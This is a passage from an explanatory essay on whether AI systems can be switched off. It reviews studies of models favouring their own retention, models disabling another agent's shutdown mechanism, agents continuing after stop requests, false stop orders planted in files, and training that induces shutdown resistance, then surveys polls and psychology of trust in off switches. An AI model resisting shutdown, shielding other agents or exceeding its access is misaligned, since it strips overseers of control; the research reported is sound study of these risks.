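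One of the researchers answered that a model which takes its goals from its instructions can also take its limits from them. People could then tell it that shutdown always comes first, and a smarter model would understand this better. He was more worried about a model that had acquired a lasting goal in training, because an instruction in the prompt might not override it. The experiments support his view of the models he tested, but they can't show what a model with a lasting goal would do, because every test that gave the model a goal did so in the prompt.

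### Models judging their replacements

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for self-preservation without asking them about it. They invented 1,000 cases in which a company could replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on standard tests. They put each case to a model twice, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement. The scores were the same both times, so if the model advised against the replacement in the first role and for it in the second, its advice depended on its role.

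Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its advice in 3.5 per cent of cases, and a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first did so in 77.7 per cent. Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their advice in more than 40 per cent of cases. In the role of the old system, they often brought up the cost and risk of switching, but they dismissed the same costs in the other role. The bias shrank when the new system was clearly better. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.2 reversed its advice in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-5.1.

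The models may have been playing the roles they were given rather than trying to protect themselves. Telling a model that it is the proposed replacement comes close to asking it to make the replacement's case. Migliarini and colleagues found that letting one Qwen model reason before answering cut its rate from 77 to 33 per cent, which suggests that much of the bias came from answering without reasoning first. Even so, a company that asks a model whether to retire it should not rely on that model's answer alone.

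### Models protecting other models

In several scenarios from a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, a model had to grade another AI agent, and an honest grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of runs when it had a record of working well with the other agent. The model itself was in no danger in the study, and the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

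An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, used five models to rerun the parts of the study with the clearest results. In most scenes, the models again protected other agents more when they had worked well with them. The exact rates are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's group also got different results when it reran that model, possibly because Google had changed it.

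Neither a drive to finish the task nor a drive to survive explains this behaviour well, because a model that inflates another agent's grade does its task badly and gains nothing for itself. When the replication replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so they showed no special loyalty to other AIs. They may have learned from human writing not to get a good colleague sacked, but the replication did not test that explanation. It also found that when Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning nearly always noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead.

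This is a problem for any plan in which one AI system decides when to shut down another. People might choose such a plan because an AI can react faster than they can, but the supervising model would have to be willing to carry out the shutdown.

### Interrupting ordinary work

A model may behave differently if it recognises that a scene was written for an experiment. For *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead took records of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one off at some point and inserted a request to stop. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

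They tested seven models 63,000 times, using six different requests. The agents failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, another such set. The rate was 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with AI. The researchers also ran smaller tests with no signature to check, and others in which they hid a false order to stop in a file the agent would read. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2.

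| Model | Kept going, with a signature to check | Kept going, with no signature | Obeyed a false order in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

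Some apparent resistance is caution that people would want. An agent that obeys any message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of the false orders. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all of them, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine orders when it had no signature to check. When it could check one, it obeyed every genuine order. The signature may not fully explain this improvement, because the accompanying instructions also reminded the agent that somebody might ask it to stop.

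The agents that kept going also behaved more mildly than in Palisade's test, usually just issuing the next command in their task. The researchers recorded only one response, or two if the agent checked the signature, so an agent that would have stopped a moment later counted the same as one that would never have stopped. Kimi K3 took a warning that it had nearly used up its budget as a reason to hurry, even though the warning included an order to stop. In roughly 180 of the 21,000 tests based on developers' conversations, agents confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, often citing unfinished work.

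Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to guess whether each record came from a test. The two models could hardly tell the developers' conversations from genuine records of real use. In these more realistic tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stopped every time. That is good evidence that these four accept a plain request to stop during programming work. However, companies had decided to release all seven models tested. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled partly because it went beyond its assigned tasks, was not among them.

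### How training can change the answer

A model that accepts shutdown now may stop doing so after more training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small sets of training examples that looked ordinary but changed a model's behaviour on an unrelated subject. The sets covered eight kinds of behaviour, one of which was arguing, bargaining or pleading when the model is told it will be shut down.

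The effects were hard to predict. Machine-learning researchers read 64 of these sets and tried to predict what each would do to a model. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Eight of the 64 were meant to produce resistance to shutdown, but about 43 did.

The models were small, with 1.7 billion parameters in the main search, and the researchers judged only what the models said in a single reply, not how they acted. Ye and colleagues also suspect a more mundane cause for many of the 43. The original model often answered questions about its own shutdown with a stock disclaimer, and almost any further training made it more willing to engage with them. Still, a company that adjusts a model for some other purpose has reason to repeat its shutdown tests afterwards.

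### From a maths problem to a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But, as with the theorems, he doubts this evidence shows that they would resist when a catastrophe is at stake. He points out that nothing terrible would have happened in Palisade's test if the model had kept going, and that it was one study of one task. He adds that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions removed it elsewhere.

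The objection that there was only one study is now much weaker, since Biyani and colleagues also found models that kept going, in other tasks and with other methods. Their results do support him in one respect, because the failures again came mainly from a few models. His point about clearer instructions is weaker than it looks, since the DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, the model that most needed such instructions.

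Thorstad's first point still stands. He expects a machine that cares about people to take a request to stop very seriously if its work is about to kill a great many people, and none of these experiments tested that. The closest the 2026 tests came to an emergency was a message that the company's live systems had failed and the agent must stop at once. Agents that kept going after this message usually said they doubted it was genuine. An agent might also doubt a real emergency warning unless it has a way to check it.

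The experiments may also make models look safer than they are. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would get a perfect score on their test. They also tested only goals that the agents had been given in the conversation, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had picked up a harmful goal in training.

No operator in any of these tests tried a second way of stopping a model that resisted shutdown. Palisade's researchers had put the shutdown mechanism where the model could tamper with it. An agent acts only through the program that runs its model, as *The Law of Stop* points out, so whoever controls that program can stop the agent without its cooperation. If Palisade's researchers had ended the program from another machine that Grok 4 couldn't reach, Grok 4 would have stopped in every run. This method works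 only if the operator keeps the agent out of that other machine, which may be hard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created an administrator account for themselves on the company's own systems.

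## What is known about why people trust the off switch

The charge of failed imagination is true of many people only if many trust the off switch because they have never pictured how it might fail. Polls give some idea of how many people trust it. There is much less evidence about why, and most of it comes from experiments that had nothing to do with AI.

### What the public believes

Pollsters often ask Americans about AI but rarely ask whether anybody could turn it off. The closest question is in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. The poll listed various abilities, including acting to prevent its own shutdown, and asked whether AI already had each one, would have it within some number of years, or never would. Fewer than half of respondents said AI could already act to prevent its own shutdown, which the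 pollsters counted as the right answer.

A wrong answer doesn't show trust in the switch, though. The pollsters marked "within 2–3 years" wrong, but somebody who chose it expects machines to start resisting shutdown soon. Others may just have been unsure. The pollsters' answer key was also open to dispute, because the models that had interfered with a shutdown by then had done so in tests where researchers left the shutdown mechanism accessible.

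Other pollsters asked about control in general. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from a group that argues for stricter rules on AI. Android Central reported the answers to another poll, probably the October survey by Yahoo/YouGov (2025).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Should there be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems? | 86% yes, 6% no |
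| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to become so advanced "that humans won't be able to control it anymore"? | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Is the risk of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI? | 66% yes |

The AIPI result shows that people want an off switch. Some may have agreed because they trust off switches, and others because they fear nobody has one. The wording also made it easy to agree, since respondents saw a statement with no argument against it. AIPI presented both sides on six other questions in the same poll, and support ranged from 55 to 70 per cent.

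The Yahoo/YouGov answers don't fit together well. 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control, but Android Central also reports that 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of the sample called both likely. Someone can hold both views, but many of these people probably reacted quickly to each question.

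Before asking respondents about the risks of superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette described it as able to "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations". Respondents who accepted that description had already accepted much of the argument against relying on an off switch.

Even so, these polls give little reason to think that most Americans take control of AI for granted. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of respondents wanted developers to hold back superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or never to build it. People who want that proof presumably don't assume that AI will be controllable.

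Some people do trust the off switch. In 2023, researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 342 disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 8.8 per cent of those 342, about 30 people (3 per cent of everyone surveyed), wrote that AI would be under human control. One of them admitted to not fully understanding AI and didn't see why somebody couldn't just shut off the computer running it. Far more of the 342, 36 per cent, wrote that other problems mattered more. But people gave these reasons unprompted, and more might have agreed with the off-switch argument if they had been asked about it.

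People can also imagine a catastrophe and carry on as before. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. A failure of imagination can't explain why someone who has just said that extinction is likely stays calm. They may feel powerless, or they may not quite mean what they said. The Yahoo/YouGov poll had found that 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, so the answers seem to depend a good deal on the wording.

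After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers in 2026, YouGov asked the British public who was to blame and what rules they wanted. Fifty-six per cent mainly blamed the company that built and deployed the system. The published findings don't include a question about whether anybody could have turned the system off in time.

A better poll would include a separate question about each premise, for example whether people would notice the danger in time. It would then describe one way the premise could fail and repeat the question. Somebody like Ruth, who had never considered that possibility, might change her answer, but somebody like Martin, who had already weighed it, would not.

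### What AI researchers believe

Russell wrote that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers, but he offered no survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, later surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Thirty-five per cent agreed with a nearly identical statement, "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field took his statements from the most frequent objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, so the reply was evidently common in conversation too.

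The word "always" probably lowered the figure, because somebody who trusts the switch in nearly every case could still disagree. The phrase "our AIs" may have raised it by leaving out systems that belong to somebody else. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly one in ten replied. He warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The survey also took place before the incidents of 2026, so a new one might find less trust.

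Field found that beliefs about AI tended to cluster into two views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and that people could turn off a system that misbehaved. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. When he asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that people could turn AIs off, and another named the belief that AI would end up destroying humans.

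The people who trusted the switch also knew less about AI safety research. One of the terms Field asked about was scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed with the statement about turning AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Safety researchers account for part of this gap, since they know the term and distrust the switch. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), they averaged 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. If so, their scores on this question add up to nine, which means none of them agreed. About 26 respondents knew the term, and the 15 per cent of them who agreed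 come to four people. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, four of the other 19 agreed, or 21 per cent. That is still only half the rate among people who didn't know the term, but 19 people are too few to be sure of the difference.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That would support the charge of failed imagination, but his figures could also mean that the scepticism came first, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The links were also often weak. For example, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

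In Field's survey, 21 per cent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's opening summary overstates their ignorance by giving this as the share who had heard of the idea at all. Field also found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard ideas in machine learning.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists have studied several habits of mind that might lead people to trust an off switch too much. One is the illusion of control, Ellen Langer's 1975 term for expecting more success than the odds justify. In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their own ticket, and others took the one the seller handed them. When Langer's team later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of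 winning.

The choosers may have asked a high price because they had picked a player they liked, rather than because they thought they were more likely to win. Another of her experiments avoids this problem. Students bet up to 25 cents a round that they would draw a higher card than their opponent, which was pure luck. They bet about 16 cents against a man who acted nervous and awkward, and about 11 cents against one who seemed confident.

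A chatbot that apologises and obeys may reassure its operator as the nervous opponent did, but this is only a suggestion, since Langer's experiments involved no machines that could resist. Unlike choosing a lottery ticket, which never affects the draw, pressing an off switch nearly always works. People are therefore right to feel in control of an ordinary computer, and any illusion would lie in expecting the same control over a very different machine.

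In a 2018 experiment, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model to help. About a third chose to rely on the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them slightly. An off switch might also make people more willing to use an AI, even if the switch would fail in a serious emergency. However, the experiment measured whether people would use a forecast, not what they believed about shutdown.

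### Knowing how to press the button

People also overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required real understanding, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain how the items worked.

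The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This fits the off switch fairly well. Turning off a computer is a procedure, and people are right to think they know it. But they would need to understand the mechanism to know what happens to the backups, the copies elsewhere and the programs an agent has already started. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse procedures with mechanisms because "How does this work?" can be a request for either. Someone who asks it about a wireless speaker, for example, usually wants to know which button to press.

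The same illusion could affect people who use AI every day. Bryson Gillette gave its respondents a quiz about AI and asked how much they thought they knew. Among those who did well in the quiz, 77 per cent thought the risk of losing control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52 per cent of those who did badly. But people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert tended to have views closer to those of the low scorers. Almost half of them supported unrestricted development. Some of them may have overrated their understanding, although many worked in technology and may have had other reasons for their views.

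*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes, without testing the idea, that AI could strengthen the illusion, since people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up or ask a machine about.

Researchers could easily test whether the illusion explains trust in the off switch. They could ask people how well they understand what it would take to shut down a widely used AI system, have them write out the steps, and ask again. People would probably feel less sure that they understood, but their opinion of the off switch might not change. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more moderate about political policies after trying to explain how they would work. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times, people again became less sure that they understood the policies but held their opinions as strongly as before.

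### Seeing a mind in a machine

People readily see intentions in moving objects. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described it as a story about living beings, with fights and pursuits. The effect varies with the object. A laptop that does nothing until somebody presses a key shows no movement that people could interpret as a chase, so they do not necessarily overestimate a computer's intentions too.

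Some of the 342 people in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey said AI could not be dangerous because it has no feelings. One said AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion. A 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner suggests that people usually judge the ability to feel separately from the ability to plan. People in that survey gave a robot almost no credit for feelings but some for planning and acting. The objection about emotion treats the two abilities as one, although a chess program can plan well enough to beat anybody without feeling anything.

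In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested how people behave when they have to switch off a machine that seems to have a mind. People played a game with a cat-shaped robot and then had to switch it off, which would erase its memory and personality. The robot begged them not to. People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off a robot that had seemed intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds for one that had seemed neither.

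Aike Horstmann and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2018 with a small humanoid robot. For 43 of the participants, the robot objected when they were about to turn it off. Thirteen of them left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to turn it off as the people whose robot did not object, all of whom turned it off.

These experiments are more relevant to whether people would use a switch than to whether they think it would work. Someone who sees AI as a tool would probably press the button without hesitation but might not expect the machine to interfere, while seeing a mind in it might lead a person to expect interference and still hesitate out of pity. The robots put nobody in danger, and participants lost nothing by leaving one on, so the 13 who did so might have acted differently in an emergency.

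### People who have changed their minds

If people trusted the switch only because they hadn't thought of the objections, hearing the objections should change their minds. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has changed his public position on AI's dangers. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that he dismissed the idea of AI overlords at a conference in 2023. By 2026 he was calling for a global treaty to ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal*. But the rapid progress of those three years could have changed his mind, rather than any objection to the off switch. There is also a story that he used to answer "just unplug it" until he was argued out of it. That would be a better example, but it is unconfirmed.

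In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said he no longer thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had already considered such machines possible, so his earlier error, if it was one, was about when they would arrive.

Single cases like these prove very little. Newspapers report a famous person's change of mind because it is surprising, and nobody counts the people who heard the same arguments and kept their opinion. People may also be wrong about why they changed their minds. Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give for their views can be rationalisations.

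Field's survey included an experiment, which is a better test. He randomly assigned each expert to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Afterwards the experts were slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

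This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With so few people, two groups would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale before we could be fairly confident that the difference was real. A few minutes of reading is also unlikely to change a settled opinion much.

### The same charge against people who fear AI

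Vivid stories can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a risk. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease spreading on campus. Some read that it caused symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch the disease, but those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought themselves less likely to catch it than students who had only read the same description.

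The experiment suggests that Joan could underestimate the risk because she found an escape hard to imagine, and that someone who has seen dozens of films about killer robots could overestimate it because they can easily picture a robot uprising.

There is some evidence that films affect opinions about dangerous machines. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have made them more afraid, or people with these worries may enjoy such films. The survey was about weapons, so it doesn't show where fear of a misaligned AI comes from.

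People who fear AI can also see a mind where there isn't one, as Heider and Simmel's students did. Many readers took Palisade's shutdown test results as a sign of a survival instinct, though unclear instructions explained at least some of the resistance. A survival instinct makes a better story than a misread instruction and is easier to remember.

Both sides may also believe what suits them, though this doesn't show which side is right. Among Field's experts, those who wanted very capable AI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. AI companies benefit if customers trust the switch, while safety researchers' funding depends on other people thinking the danger is real.

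Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. At a conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and typically answered 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension, and typically answered 0.47 per cent. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave people a reason for the suspension and made it easier to believe.

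The same effect adds plausibility to a story in which an AI steals a password, rents servers and persuades a laboratory to make a pathogen, and to one in which an alert engineer sees a strange message, telephones her boss and cuts the power just in time. But each added detail makes the story less likely, because it is one more thing that has to happen.

Some experts instead doubt the danger because the chain is so long. In the AI discussion in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), the panellist Rush found the danger hard to see because it involved so many steps. Thorstad raises a more exact version of this doubt, objecting that the shutdown theorems need further assumptions before they predict a catastrophe.

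### Multiplying the steps

The doubt about long chains has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, for example that somebody builds a very capable system, that it is misaligned, that it gets access to dangerous equipment, that it uses it to do harm, and that nobody stops it. If each step has a chance of 0.8 and they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

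A story can be unlikely as a whole even when each of its steps is likely. This also applies to the argument that an AI is safe because it can be switched off. That argument has four premises, and if they are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

Someone who rejects the first chain for having too many steps should be equally wary of the second. A risk of 0.33 would also be very high, and few people would board a plane with a one in three chance of crashing.

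People who fear AI have also estimated the risk by multiplying the chances of separate steps. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave them chances of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent. The product is about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, so multiplying his figures is correct whether or not the steps are independent. Multiplication gives the wrong answer when people estimate each step on its own. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A chance of one half at each stage gave him an overall chance of about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the following year, which doesn't prove that 2 per cent was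 wrong. But a candidate who has survived four stages has shown a strength that will help him in the fifth.

The steps towards a catastrophe may also share a cause. Suppose nobody knows whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control, and the two are equally likely. If it is hard, each of the five steps has a chance of 0.95, and if it is easy, 0.65. Each step still has an average chance of 0.8, but the chance of all five is now

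(0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.44.

The chance that all five steps happen could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how the steps are connected. It would be 0.8 if they always happened together, and 0 if exactly one step failed each time.

The range for the off switch is narrower. Each of the four premises fails one time in ten, so the chance that all four hold is between 0.6, if no two ever fail together, and 0.9, if they always fail together. The figure of 0.66 is close to the worst case.

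How reassuring that is depends on what the 0.9 is an average of. Suppose nine in ten systems are fairly tame, and each premise has a chance of about 0.98 of holding for them. The tenth is very capable, can hide what it is doing and can persuade its operators, so each premise has a chance of only 0.2. The average for each premise is still 0.9, and all four hold about 82 per cent of the time, which is better than the simple sum suggests. But for the capable system, all four hold less than one time in 500.

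The two calculations also overlap, because the last of the five steps is that nobody stops the machine. If someone gives each premise a 0.9 chance of holding, the switch has about a 0.34 chance of failing, so they can't also give that last step a 0.8 chance. Replacing 0.8 with 0.34 lowers the chance of the catastrophe from 0.33 to 0.14. Someone who is thinking of the very capable system would instead raise the last step to almost 1, which would raise the chance of the catastrophe to about 0.41.
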